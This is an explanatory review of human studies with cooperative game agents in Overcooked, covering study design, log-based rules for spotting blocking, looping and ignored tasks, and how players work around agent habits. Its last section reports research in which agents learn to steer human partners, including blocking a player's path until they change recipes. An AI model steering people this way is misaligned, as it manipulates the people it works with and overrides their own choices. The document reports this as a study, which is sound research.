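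The players ranked the agents before the scored games began, so the ranking reflects what it was like to explore with each agent and can't reflect anything that happened while people were trying to win.

Paying people for points strengthens the instruction to score. Strouse and colleagues paid $4.00 plus $0.10 for each soup, and the average bonus was $6.74. That is about 67 soups over 20 episodes, or 3.4 per episode, so a player who spent one episode experimenting would have given up roughly 34 cents. That is a small amount, but the bonus made up most of people's earnings and may have led them to settle for the first routine that worked. It also rewards giving way to a stubborn agent, because a soup pays the same whichever partner steps aside. A paid study will therefore probably find more workarounds than an unpaid one, and a researcher should report the payment with the results.

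### Matching the agent's speed

People cannot act at every step of the game as agents can. The game with three cooking stations in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* runs at ten steps per second, but people take only three or four actions per second. Strouse and colleagues ran their game at five steps per second, and one player still described moving more slowly than their agent partners.

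Yu and colleagues slowed their agent by inserting seven idle steps before each of its steps, so it acted on one step in eight. In earlier trials, people had felt uncomfortable with a much faster agent and had been able to contribute little to the score. When an agent does nearly everything itself, a player's best option may be to stand in a corner. A researcher would record that as a workaround, although it is mostly a response to the agent's speed.

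The study with the ten-step game also slowed its agents to a human pace, which may harm their long-term planning, according to the paper. For example, an agent in training gets 20 actions while a soup cooks. If the clock keeps running while the agent idles, an agent that acts on one step in eight gets only two or three. It might then bring the dish late every time, and the player would learn to fetch the dish instead. The researcher would have created the agent's lateness by slowing it, so researchers should watch each agent play at its reduced speed before the study begins.

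The time an agent takes to compute its moves matters much less. Wang and colleagues measured between 0.54 and 2.41 milliseconds per step for their four agents, while a step lasts 200 milliseconds in a game that runs at five steps per second.

### A worked design for a study of workarounds

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people learn to work around an agent that always circles Coordination Ring in the same direction, and how this affects the score. The design below borrows from the studies above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

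The first step is to find the agents' habits. Researchers can train self-play agents from different seeds and pair each with two scripted partners, one that walks clockwise and one that walks anticlockwise. They can then keep the agents that stick to their own direction even when they meet a partner head-on, until they have four for each direction.

The experimenter then divides the players at random into two groups. In the same-partner group, each person plays eight rounds with one agent, which walks clockwise for half the group and anticlockwise for the other half. In the changing-partner group, each person plays one round with each of the eight agents, in random order. Both groups get the same practice, but only the same-partner group can learn a particular partner.

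| Rounds | Partner | Instruction | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | None | Learn the controls and make soup | None |
| 3–10 | One agent for the same-partner group, eight agents for the changing-partner group | Score as many points as possible | $0.10 per soup |
| 11–14 | A new agent that walks the opposite way from the one in round 10 | Score as many points as possible | $0.10 per soup |
| 15–16 | The agent from round 10 | Try things you stopped doing or never tried | None |

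The solo rounds give each player a reference score. Rounds 11 to 14 show what happens to a workaround when it no longer fits. In the last two rounds, a player who has been walking clockwise to suit the agent may try counterclockwise again. If the player and agent collide, the agent still has its habit and the workaround was helping. Free play comes last because it would otherwise teach people about the agent before the scored rounds.

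Each round lasts 80 seconds (400 steps at five steps per second). The 16 rounds take a little over 21 minutes, leaving time for questions in a session of about 40 minutes. The agent acts on two steps out of every three, or 3.3 times per second, which is within the human range of three to four. This speed should stay the same for everyone throughout the study, because an agent that sped up along with the player would no longer be the same partner.

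Wang and colleagues used eight rounds, but that may not be enough. A small pilot of 20 rounds, as in McDonald and Gonzalez's study, would show when scores stop rising.

A common rule of thumb gives the number of people to include in each group:

n = 16 × (s / d)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores and d is the smallest difference between the groups that the researcher wants to detect. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Yu and colleagues recorded standard deviations of about 20 to 39 points for scores with people in Coordination Ring. With s = 30 and d = 20 (one soup), n is 36 per group. That is a starting point, because the pilot will give a better value for s. A measure such as the number of collisions needs its own calculation.

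A researcher who needs 36 usable players per group should recruit more than that, because some data will be unusable. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* dropped games by inactive players and questionnaires from people who failed trap questions, which are meant to catch people who aren't reading. Judging by the degrees of freedom in its statistical tests, which depend on the number of people included, about 86 of its 119 players remained in the analysis of scores and about 64 in the analysis of ratings. With similar losses, the researcher would need to recruit about 50 people per group for scores, or 67 if the ratings matter just as much.

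Four kinds of record are worth keeping:

- **The state of the kitchen at every step.** This includes both cooks' positions, the way they face and what they hold, as well as what is in each pot and how long it has been cooking.
- **Every key press and its time.** A player who walks into the agent stays on the same square, exactly like a player who is waiting. Only the key press shows the difference.
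- **The agent's side of the game.** Save the name of the network, the probability it gave to each action at every step, and a check that its memory was empty at the start of each round. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* shows what a record of situations makes possible. Of 5,000 situations that the CoMeDi agent met while playing with people, 2,349 matched one particular convention with a probability above 50%.
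- **Game events.** Yu and colleagues list pick-ups, placements and deliveries, and also sort placements by what they do to the pot. An "optimal" placement leaves the best reward that the pot can still earn unchanged, while a "catastrophic" one reduces it from something to nothing. These categories are most useful in kitchens with two ingredients.

Wang and colleagues asked players for ratings and comments after each block of eight rounds, so players had to recall the first round after playing seven more. Asking about the agent's habits after every round would avoid this, but it would also prompt players to look for habits they might not have noticed. The early questions should therefore be neutral, and direct questions about habits should wait until the main block is over.

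| After round | Question | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | What, if anything, will you do differently in the next round? | A sentence |
| 10 | How predictable was your last partner? How frustrating? | Seven-point scales |
| 10 | Did your last partner do anything that got in your way? Did you change anything because of it? | A few sentences |
| 14 | Would you rather play again with your partner from round 10 or your partner from round 14, and how strongly? | Five-point scale, as in the study by Strouse and colleagues |
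| 16 | Did the partner you have just played with change how it played during the session? Did you? | Two separate answers |

The answers after rounds 3 and 6 record what a player intends to do in the next round. A player who writes "go the other way round" and then does so has changed direction on purpose, while one who writes nothing and still changes direction may not have planned to.

The last row needs two questions because a single question can leave it unclear who changed. For example, the questionnaire in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* includes the item "the team's fluency improved over time", which doesn't distinguish changes in the player from changes in the partner. The experimenter should collect both answers before explaining that none of the agents could learn.

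## Recognising blocking, looping and ignored subtasks

Researchers have to identify an agent's habits from a full log of positions, key presses and game events. Three failures keep coming up in studies with people: the agent gets in the player's way, repeats itself without getting anything done, or leaves part of the cooking undone. Each looks different in the log, and any of them can go unnoticed if researchers look only at the score.

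### Blocking

The floor of Coordination Ring is a loop of eight squares, and a cook can reach the two pots only from the top-right square. A cook standing there blocks the other from using either pot.

The self-play agents that kept colliding with people in this kitchen usually moved in only one direction for each subtask, such as carrying onions. Carroll and colleagues saw something similar in Cramped Room. After picking up a soup, the agent went right, then down, then served, even when a person was standing in the corner to its right. Going down first would have avoided the person and taken one extra step.

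An agent can also block people by standing still. In the study by Yu and colleagues, FCP agents tended to fetch a dish as soon as one pot was full and then wait beside it, as did agents trained with TrajDiv, a method that, like MEP, rewards a pool of partners for differing from each other. These agents didn't go round the other way when a person stood between them and the dishes, or step aside when someone needed to get past. Players called blocking the most annoying thing about this kitchen, and only the HSP agent made way for them. This difference didn't show in the scores. From the first of the two starting positions, teams with the FCP, MEP, TrajDiv and HSP agents all averaged between 185 and 193 points, with the HSP team near the bottom of that range.

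In a log, a step is blocked when a cook presses a direction but stays on the same square because the other cook is on the square ahead or is trying to enter it at the same moment. The other cook's position matters because a cook who turns to face a counter also presses a direction without moving. The log also shows which cook moved away first, so a researcher can count how often the player and the agent each gave way.

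Strouse and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of steps in which each player moved. They reasoned that a player who moves more may be colliding less. Their FCP agent moved in 35% of the 300 steps. It moved more than the other agents in every layout except Forced Coordination, where the cooks can't collide. People moved rarely, which self-play agents never see a partner do in training. But an agent that walks in circles would score high on this measure, and one that waits in a sensible place for soup would score low, so the measure can't identify blocking by itself.

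Players' descriptions fit the logs. One player told Strouse and colleagues that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the player moved. Wang and colleagues published what their 36 players wrote about each agent in Coordination Ring. In about 30 of the 144 comments, players mention an agent blocking them or bumping into them. The HSP agent drew at least ten of these comments, and the BC, MEP and CooT agents drew six or seven each.

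In the earlier study, the HSP agent was the one that made way for people in the same kitchen, but Wang and colleagues trained their own version. They gave the final agent 10 million steps of training, while Yu and colleagues gave theirs 100 million. The newer agent was also much weaker, earning about 40 points in 200 steps with people, while the earlier one earned about 185 in 400. A researcher therefore can't assume that an agent will make way just because another agent trained with the same method did.

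Researchers can also ask players about obstruction directly in a questionnaire. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, players rated CECP lower for interference than the other five agents. These ratings are easy to compare, but they don't show where the agent got in the way or what it was doing there.

### Looping and freezing

A looping agent repeats actions without making progress. It may keep walking into the other cook, or circle the kitchen holding the same onion. An agent that freezes is in the shortest possible loop, making the same choice at every step while nothing changes.

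The clearest cases come from behavior-cloned models, such as those that Carroll and colleagues had to free with random moves once a clone had been in the same position for three steps. If only one of the six actions would free the clone, it would take six random tries on average to find it.

Suppose each cook always makes the same choice in the same kitchen state. If one step leaves the state unchanged, the next step will too, and the cooks stay stuck until the game ends. If the state returns to an earlier one after, say, eight steps, they repeat those eight steps for the rest of the game. A soup that is still cooking can break the pattern, because its timer is part of the state. So can an agent's memory, because it changes even when the kitchen doesn't. A little randomness in the cooks' choices also helps. If the chance of an action that breaks the loop is 10% at each step, the chance of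 still being stuck after 20 steps is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

Planning agents had the same problem. They search for the best sequence of actions, given a prediction of what their partner will do. Carroll and colleagues had a planner use one clone to predict its partner's actions, then paired it with a different clone. Both clones always chose their most likely action, because allowing for chance would have made the search too slow. The planner got stuck in loops, which often lasted for the rest of the game and left the pair with few points or none. If the planner waits for its partner to move and the partner never does, nothing makes either one change its behaviour.

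Players notice both kinds of loop. One person in the study by Wang and colleagues wrote that the HSP agent "seems like walking in circle", and another that it would "spin around for no reason". Several players also described agents freezing. One said the CooT agent did nothing for a while whenever the player took a soup the agent was about to collect. Another wrote that in round 7 the BC agent stood still for "about 15 mins" while both pots were full of soup. A round lasted only about 40 seconds, so the player must have meant 15 seconds, or roughly 75 of the round's 200 steps. Players are good at remembering that an agent froze, but the log is a better source for how long the freeze lasted.

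This BC agent copied trained agents rather than people, and it chose its actions from the current state alone. Wang and colleagues point out that such an agent's mistakes compound, because each one takes it further from its training examples. That may be what happened in round 7, although the comment isn't enough to confirm it.

A rule like the random action also hides an agent's looping habit from researchers, because the agent will rarely stay stuck for long. The log should record every time the rule takes over, since each takeover means the rule interrupted a loop.

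### Ignored subtasks

Some agents keep busy but never do a particular job. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents trained by Carroll and colleagues used only the top pot, while people used both. When the person was filling the bottom pot, the agent would wait for them to deliver a soup from the top one. It looked frozen on screen because it ignored the bottom pot.

Strouse and colleagues measured this habit with a preference gap. If a player used one pot a times and the other b times, then

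gap = |a − b| / (a + b)

The gap runs from 0, when a player uses both pots equally, to 1, when the player uses only one. The FCP agent's gap was 0.11, so it used its preferred pot 55.5% of the time. The gap for people was 0.14, and the other agents strongly preferred one pot.

The gap is unreliable when the counts are small. A player who chooses between two pots by tossing a coin, and uses a pot four times in a game, has an average gap of 0.375 without preferring either. Adding the counts over many games fixes this, but only if every game involves the same trained agent. If one agent uses only the left pot and another only the right, their combined gap can be 0.

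In the two kitchens with tomatoes, Yu and colleagues counted specific actions by the agent. These are averages per game with people who were trying to score as many points as possible:

| Measure | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many Orders: soups the agent took from the middle pot | 1.93 | 2.03 | 1.33 | 5.64 |
| Many Orders: team score | 316.8 | 320.6 | 323.5 | 382.5 |
| Distant Tomato: wrong ingredient added to a pot with tomatoes | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
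| Distant Tomato: tomato added to a pot with tomatoes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

In Many Orders, most players said that the agents other than HSP used only the pot in front of them and ignored the middle one, even when the player tried to use it. The counts support this, as the HSP agent took 3.6 more soups from the middle pot than the MEP agent. The HSP agent's team also scored about 60 points more, which is worth three soups.

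In Distant Tomato, an FCP, MEP or TrajDiv agent spoiled a tomato soup only once every two or three games, but it could do so only when a pot had tomatoes in it, and many people cooked onions. A more useful measure is what agents added to pots that had tomatoes in them. The HSP agent added a tomato in 1.41 cases out of 1.62 (87%), and the other three never did. Studies that count mistakes should also count the opportunities to make them, because an agent can appear to have improved when its partner has simply stopped cooking tomatoes.

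Whether an action is a mistake also depends on the recipes. Adding an onion to a pot with one tomato is a mistake in Distant Tomato but not in Many Orders, which has a mixed recipe. A rule for detecting mistakes in the logs that was written for one kitchen may therefore give false results in the other.

Players also described smaller failures that the usual counts don't capture. At least three people who played with CooT complained that it wouldn't add an onion to the pot that already had some. If one pot has two onions and the other has one, the cooks have fetched enough for a soup but nothing is cooking. A researcher can measure this by counting the steps in which the two pots together hold at least three onions but neither has a soup cooking or ready.

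Other players complained about agents that picked up a dish when no soup was cooking. Yu and colleagues define picking up a dish as useful if there are no dishes on the counters and the cooks have taken fewer dishes than there are soups, finished or unfinished. This definition catches some pointless trips, but it misses the problem with the FCP agent that fetches a dish early, which counts as useful, and then waits with it in front of the pots.

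In Counter Circuit, the job that agents ignore is passing onions over the middle counter. The HSP agent was the only one that could do this from both the top and the bottom of the kitchen, and it completed the most passes with people. Counting passes from a log means matching each onion that one cook puts on a counter square with the other cook picking it up from the same square. Counting only the onions on the counter would include those that nobody collected. In Coordination Ring, one player in the study by Wang and colleagues complained that the MEP agent left an onion that the player had put on the middle counter for it.

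An agent that never does a job may still be a good partner if the player is happy to do it. One player told Strouse and colleagues that some partners "seemed to chose a role and stick with it", and that this seemed the most efficient approach. McDonald and Gonzalez counted deliveries by the person and the agent separately over 20 episodes, and found that the team's performance stayed about the same while the shares changed. An agent may therefore stop delivering because its partner has started to deliver first, rather than because it has developed a fault.

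### Coding players' comments

Wang and colleagues also sorted their 144 comments into categories to compare the agents. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for the first pass. With one prompt, they asked it to list the negative comments about each agent, and with another, the comments that mentioned adaptation. In both cases, the model had to decide on its criteria before going through the comments one by one. A researcher then checked every comment the model had picked out and reviewed the ones it had left out.

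| Agent | Negative comments, out of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 19 | "It always blocks my way" |
| MEP | 11 | "keep bump into me" |
| HSP | 21 | "spin around for no reason" |
| CooT | 13 | "It didn't put onion to the pot which already had onion inside" |

These totals show how many players were unhappy with each agent, but not how often it blocked them, looped or ignored a job. The model was prompted to look for negative comments, so "not very smart" counts as much as a detailed complaint about blocking. It was also instructed to ignore comments that mentioned an improvement, which makes an agent look better if players thought it improved, even if it blocked them at first. One player wrote that the HSP agent had blocked their path and refused to back down, but had learned to give way over time, and that comment isn't in the total.

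The researcher's check missed some errors. The published lists count "Nice guy." as a negative comment about BC, though the player may have been sarcastic, and "okay" as a negative comment about HSP. They leave out a comment that begins "Disappointed" and says CooT wouldn't adapt and wasted a lot of time. Correcting these three would change the totals to 18 for BC, 20 for HSP and 14 for CooT. BC and HSP would still have the most complaints, but differences of two or three comments between agents mean little.

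The model was also given the names of the algorithms, although the players had known the agents only by colour. It would be safer to remove the names, shuffle the comments and ask separately whether the agent blocked the player, repeated itself, froze or left a job undone. Two people could then code the same comments independently and report how often they agreed. A comment could belong to several categories, and praise would not cancel a complaint.

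Wang and colleagues coded the comments partly to check for a halo effect, in which people who like an agent judge everything about it more kindly. Comments alone can't show whether this happened, because the same people wrote them after the same games, but the game logs can. If players complain less about blocking by one agent but the log shows just as many blocked steps, they felt differently about the same amount of blocking.

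### Simple rules for finding failures in a log

The four rules below are a starting point for a game that runs at five steps per second. Nobody has tested these exact thresholds with people.

| Failure | Flag it when | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The other cook stopped someone from moving in five of the last seven steps | The player is getting in the agent's way on purpose |
| Freezing | The agent has kept the same position, direction and item for ten of its own turns | The agent is waiting for soup |
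| Circling | The agent reaches a square for the third time with the same item, without picking up or putting down anything in between | All the pots are full and the agent has nothing to do |
| Ignored job | The agent did a job in fewer than one in ten of at least 20 chances | The player usually got there first |

In this invented trace from Coordination Ring, the squares are numbered clockwise from the bottom left corner, so square 5 is the corner by the pots and square 8 is next to the serving area. The player is carrying an onion that would complete the soup in the second pot. The agent has been standing in square 5 with a dish since step 94, waiting for the soup in the first pot.

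| Step | Player's square | Player's key | Agent's square | Agent's action | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 6 | Up | 5 | Stay | The player can't enter the corner |
| 102 | 6 | Up | 5 | Stay | Same |
| 103 | 6 | None | 5 | Stay | The player presses nothing |
| 104 | 6 | Up | 5 | Stay | The player can't enter the corner |
| 105 | 6 | Up | 5 | Interact | The agent takes the finished soup |
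| 106 | 6 | Up | 5 | Down | The cooks walk into each other |
| 107 | 6 | Up | 5 | Down | Same |
| 108 | 6 | Up | 5 | Down | Same |
| 109 | 6 | Down | 5 | Down | The player backs away and the agent follows |
| 110 | 7 | Left | 6 | Down | Same |

The blocking rule flags step 106, the fifth blocked step in six. It allows for gaps like the one at step 103. In the log, the player gives way at step 109. The agent could have reached the serving area by going round the other way, in five moves instead of three.

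The freezing rule flags step 103, the agent's tenth turn in the same place. This is a false alarm because the soup is ready two steps later and the agent takes it at once. The researcher could change the rule to ignore an agent that is holding a dish and facing a pot that is still cooking. The agent is still keeping the player out of the corner, but the blocking rule covers that.

Now suppose the player sees that the soup is nearly ready and waits at square 6 without pressing anything. The agent keeps them out of the corner for just as long, but the log has no blocked steps before step 106. The blocking rule therefore misses players who wait patiently, as well as those who have learned to arrive later or take another route, even if the agent's habit hasn't changed. A second measure helps detect the blocking of patient players by counting the steps in which the player is next to the corner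 with an onion and the agent is standing in it without using a pot.

Slowing the agent down causes another kind of error. If the agent acts on only one step in eight, as in the study by Yu and colleagues, it can't step aside for up to seven steps, so the blocking rule would flag almost every meeting, even when the agent's next action is to step aside. The researcher should count the agent's turns instead of steps, as the freezing rule does.

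The circling rule can wrongly flag agents that have nothing to do. In the same study, the scripted partner that only puts onions in pots walks to a random empty square when every pot is full. It may pass the same square three times with the same onion, but it will go back to work as soon as a pot is free. Flagging circling only while a pot has room would remove most of these false alarms.

A ten-step trace can't show that an agent ignores a job, because the agent needs to have had many chances to do it. The researcher has to decide what counts as a chance. For the middle pot in Many Orders, a chance might be any moment when a soup is ready there, the agent is holding an empty dish and the player isn't already on the way with one. Without the last condition, an agent paired with a quick player would seem to be ignoring the pot.

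Before using the rules on people's games, a researcher can try them on agents with known habits. Wang and colleagues trained one partner with a reward for staying on the same square and another with a penalty for it. The freezing rule should flag the first much more often than the second. Someone who hasn't seen the flags can then watch a sample of flagged and unflagged moments from a pilot study and say which ones show a real failure. If the rules need new thresholds, it is best to set them before comparing the agents, because a small change could affect which agent seems to block people most.

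## How players reroute around a habit

In Cramped Room, the self-play agents that Carroll and colleagues trained always carried a finished soup through the top right corner, even when a person was standing there. People learned this during the game and kept out of the corner when the agent was delivering a soup, while the agent went on playing as before. This was a small adjustment, since the player only had to leave one square free for a few steps per soup.

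Other habits require bigger adjustments from the player. Depending on the agent, a player may have to walk round the kitchen in a direction they didn't choose, do whatever job the agent leaves, stop using a pot or a counter, or give up on working together. The evidence is better for smaller adjustments, because an observer can see someone step aside but can't distinguish a player who has stopped using a pot from one who never wanted to use it.

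### Stepping aside

A player steps aside by waiting or moving so that the agent can keep to its route. In Coordination Ring, this ended the collisions with self-play agents. Players sometimes had to step aside for the human-model agent too, when it was carrying a plate to a finished soup.

A jam can last a long time when neither cook gives way. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a jam between two trained agents in a one-minute game. One agent was trying to take a plate to a pot, and the other blocked its way for about 11 seconds. The two took another 7 seconds to resolve the jam, which used up nearly a third of the game in total. A person would probably have moved much sooner.

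### Whether adaptation explains the 2019 scores

In the 2019 study, 60 people each played with one of three kinds of agent: a self-play agent, a human-model agent, or an agent from population-based training, in which several agents train together and altered copies of the best replace the worst. The kind of agent significantly affected the score (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < .01). The human-model agent scored higher than both of the others in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of them in the other two.

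The agent trained with a model of human play beat the self-play agents by less when paired with real people than in simulation, where a clone of human play stood in for the person. Carroll and colleagues guess that people narrowed the gap by adapting. Unlike a clone, a person can learn how to get good play from an agent with odd habits. This would help the self-play agents most, because their habits take the most learning.

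What people did in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring fits the guess. But the gap could also have narrowed because the human-model agent did worse with people. It had trained with a clone that, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, was probably more like the clone used for testing than like a real person. Suppose the self-play agent earns 100 points with the test clone and the human-model agent earns 160. With people, that gap could shrink to 30 points in two ways. If the agents earn 130 and 160, the players may have adapted to the self-play agent. If they earn 100 and 130, the human-model agent did worse and nobody needs to have adapted.

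A rise in the self-play agent's score wouldn't be enough to show that players were working around its habits. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, most of the clones trained to imitate people did worse than an average person, so almost any agent should score higher there with a real partner than with a clone.

The study also couldn't show when a player adapted, because each person played one game in each kitchen and the results are averages over whole games. If the guess is right, teams with a self-play agent should improve more between the first and second halves of a game than teams with a human-model agent. A researcher could check this with the original logs, without recruiting new players.

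Two later studies suggest that adaptation has limits. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, the human-model agent still outscored the self-play agent with the 114 participants (p < .001), so anything those players learned in a one-minute game did not close the gap. McDonald and Gonzalez kept 23 people with the same self-play agent for 20 episodes of Cramped Room and found no significant change in the team's score. The teams had room to improve, since two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 soups per episode, clearly more than the agent did with a person. Over 20 episodes, 18 pairs of people improved steadily.

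McDonald and Gonzalez think the players probably kept learning, but that the agent could do most of the work alone, which hid their progress. The players may also have adapted during the first episode, as Carroll and colleagues saw people do, leaving little to gain afterwards. Pay could also have contributed. The bonus was $0.03 per soup up to $1.50, so a team that delivered five soups per episode would have reached the limit halfway through. But the pairs of people had the same limit and still improved, so pay is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The guess from 2019 is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

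### Adopting the agent's direction

Li and colleagues compared their training method, COLE, with four others. COLE gives an agent extra practice with the partners it cooperates with worst. Each of 130 students played two one-minute games in each of the five standard kitchens, one with the COLE agent and one with a self-play, population-based, FCP or MEP agent.

In Coordination Ring, the MEP agent did slightly better than the COLE agent. Li and colleagues found that the MEP agent always went anticlockwise when playing with people, who adapted to it easily. They write that people did this "by selecting the opposite direction", but the floor is a loop one square wide, so cooks going opposite ways would meet head-on. They most likely mean that players switched to the agent's direction. The COLE agent changed its route to suit the situation, which Li and colleagues think led to more conflicts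 with people.

This workaround takes almost no extra time in the Ring, where both directions are equally long. It is also quick to learn, since each player had only one minute with the MEP agent in that kitchen. But Li and colleagues don't report how many players changed direction, or when. Some probably went anticlockwise from the start and had nothing to work around. A 5-yuan bonus for reaching a target score in each kitchen also gave players a reason to go along with the agent.

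Another training run could produce an MEP agent that goes clockwise instead of anticlockwise. Zhang and colleagues allowed for such differences by drawing each player's agent at random from eight trained separately. This gives a fairer picture of a training method, but if four of the agents went each way, an average over players would hide that every player had to adapt to a fixed direction.

### Taking the job the agent leaves

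Some agents stick to one job, and the player can take the other. One player told Strouse and colleagues that some partners stuck to one role, such as being "in charge" of filling the pot, which left the player to plate and deliver the soup. It's unclear from the comment which agent the player meant, and each player had met several kinds, so the behavior can't be credited to FCP.

A player who takes whatever job the agent leaves gives up the choice of job. This may not matter if the agent has taken a useful one, but it matters more when the agent leaves most of the work. From one starting position in Asymmetric Advantages, the human-model agent that Carroll and colleagues trained had learned to let its partner do most of the hard work, so a person who took the remaining job there would do most of the cooking.

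A player who delivers a growing share of the soups over several episodes may have found a job that suits the agent's habits, or may have become quick enough to reach the finished soup first. The log could help distinguish the two. A player who is working around the agent should start leaving the onions to it and waiting near the pot with a dish, while one who is only faster should do more of every job.

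### Giving up a pot or a handoff

When an agent ignores a pot, players have a reason to stop using it too. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the self-play agents waited by the top pot while people filled the bottom one. A player could have ended the wait by using only the top pot, but Carroll and colleagues don't report that anyone did.

The pot counts from Strouse and colleagues suggest that rerouting was uncommon, because people used the two pots almost equally even though most agents strongly preferred one. This is weak evidence, since opposite preferences can cancel out when counts from several games are added.

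A player can also give up a recipe. When the FCP agent that Yu and colleagues trained spoils a tomato soup, the player can start guarding the pot or switch to onions. Onions are the better choice in Distant Tomato anyway, so a researcher can't tell from the soups alone whether a player who cooks onions has given up on tomatoes. Asking players before the first game which soup they plan to make would help.

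Handoffs are easier to abandon because they need both cooks. One player in the study by Strouse and colleagues, who moved more slowly than the agents, preferred partners that would accept tomatoes and plates, and found it difficult when a partner worked independently. Passing items over a counter saves slow players the most walking, so they lose the most when an agent ignores what they put down.

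*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) introduced GAMMA, a method that trains agents with a more varied set of partners. One player in the study started putting onions on the counter to save trips, noticed the agent doing the same, and took this as a sign that the agent had learned from them. An agent that picks up or copies a handoff early gives the player a reason to continue. If the first two or three onions stay on the counter, the player will probably stop passing them, and the log will show few failed handoffs because there were few attempts. Researchers should therefore count attempts as well as successes, and compare early episodes with late ones.

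### Working alone

A player who has given up on handoffs may end up cooking whole soups alone while the agent does the same. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) measures how much two cooks depend on each other. It describes each action by what it requires and what it changes, so a program can find where one cook's action relies on the other's, such as when one picks up an onion the other left on the counter. Cooks who each fetch their own onions and fill their own pots don't depend on each other, even if they earn just as many points.

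The study paired leading agents with people and with models of human play. These teams scored well, but the cooks consistently depended on each other very little, and a higher score did not necessarily mean better teamwork. A team can therefore score well with its two cooks working separately.

Low dependence doesn't show that players chose to work alone because of the agent's habits. Some may never have tried anything else, and in Cramped Room they have little need to. To call working alone a workaround, a researcher would need to see players try to cooperate in the early episodes and then stop. A record of how each person cooks alone would also help. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, each player played two games alone in a kitchen before two 40-second rounds with each agent. If a player's routes and jobs with an agent move back towards their solo routine over several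 rounds, the player has probably stopped relying on the agent.

How much a workaround slows a player down depends on the kitchen. Someone who cooks alone in Counter Circuit has to carry every onion round the long counter. In Forced Coordination, cooking alone isn't possible, so a player with an unhelpful partner can only wait or try another way of passing things.

### Why a consistent habit is easier to work around

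A workaround depends on predicting what the agent will do next. Suppose an agent in Coordination Ring usually goes clockwise but sometimes, at random, goes the other way, and the player has to choose a direction before each trip. A player who has learned the agent's usual direction can match it, and the two will collide only when the agent goes the other way. The table shows how much this helps.

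| Share of trips the agent makes in its usual direction | Trips with a collision if the player picks a direction at random | Trips with a collision if the player matches the usual direction | Trips the player has to watch first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 0% | 1 |
| 90% | 50% | 10% | 2 or 3 |
| 60% | 50% | 40% | About 54 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | There is no usual direction to find |

The last column gives the average number of trips before the odds in favour of one direction reach 81 to 1. Each trip by a 90% agent multiplies the odds for the direction it took by 9 (0.9 / 0.1), so two trips the same way are enough. Each trip by a 60% agent multiplies them by only 1.5, and its frequent trips the other way undo much of the gain. If the 60% agent makes about 15 onion trips per game, the 54 trips needed take three to four games, and most people would reasonably stop looking for a pattern before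 then. Even after learning the habit, the player would avoid only one collision in five.

Real agents are rarely random in this way. An agent may follow a rule that depends on something the player doesn't notice, such as how long a soup has been cooking. Until the player learns that rule, the agent is as hard to predict as a random one. This may have happened to the player who told Strouse and colleagues that they couldn't find a way to adapt to chaotic partners. Another said that finding a strategy that worked took quite some time with some partners and was "almost instant" with others.

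People who compared agents in the GAMMA study also valued consistency. They described the GAMMA agents as logical and consistent, and one said that the FCP agent "didn't behave logically". *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* hypothesizes that an agent makes mistakes and becomes unpredictable when a person does something that none of its training partners did. If this is right, a player who tries to adapt to such an agent can make it more erratic, because each new attempt may lead to another unfamiliar situation. A self-play agent that walks the same route whatever the player does at least stays predictable while the player experiments.

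### What a standoff costs

In this example with invented numbers, an episode lasts 400 steps, and a team whose members never block each other delivers a soup every 40 steps. Once per soup, the player and the agent meet in a narrow passage. If the player holds their ground, the standoff lasts 8 steps, while going around takes 2.

| What happens in each cycle | Steps per soup | Soups in 400 steps | Soups lost | Points |
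|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cooks never meet | 40 | 10 | 0 | 200 |
| The player takes the detour | 42 | 9 | 1 | 180 |
| The cooks have a standoff | 48 | 8 | 2 | 160 |

The workaround saves one soup, or 20 points, but doesn't recover the full score. The detour slows the team by about 5% and the standoff by 17%, but counting only finished soups exaggerates the loss from the detour.

Suppose the player has k standoffs before discovering the detour. Nine soups then take 48k + 42(9 − k) = 378 + 6k steps, which fits into 400 steps only if k is 3 or less. A player who learns after one standoff and a player who learns after three therefore both deliver nine soups. A player who needs four standoffs delivers eight, the same as someone who never learns. To find out when players adapt, researchers need to look at the moves as well as the score.

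The detour also saves time only if the cooks would otherwise meet often enough. It adds 2 steps to every cycle and saves 8 steps only in cycles that would have had a standoff. If standoffs would happen in fewer than one cycle in four, the direct route is faster on average. A player who doesn't work around the habit may therefore still understand the agent perfectly well.

The example assumes that every delay pushes back the next soup. In the actual game, a soup cooks for 20 steps, and a standoff during that time may not delay the next one if neither cook has anything useful to do. But a standoff that stops a cook from adding the last onion delays the start of cooking.

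### Agents that steer the player

An agent can also block a player because blocking earns it points. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents to change what their partners did. Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded games, without having it play. The agent learns how much reward tends to follow each action, and a penalty keeps it from overrating actions that aren't in the recordings.

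In one experiment, the team earned double for any soup that the person delivered. The agent learned to put a plate on the counter near the person and leave to fetch ingredients. In one recorded game, the person dropped their onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Hong and colleagues checked that nobody in the training games had put down a plate to influence a partner. Some people in those games had put plates down and others had picked up plates, and the agent combined the two behaviors.

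Another experiment used Counter Circuit and a more open version of Asymmetric Advantages, and the team earned double for soups made only of tomatoes. Here the agent also kept a running estimate of its partner's strategy, based on the four previous states of the game. It blocked the player when they seemed to be heading for the onions, and went back to its own work once they turned to tomatoes. Hong and colleagues hoped that players would keep choosing tomatoes even when the onions were no longer blocked.

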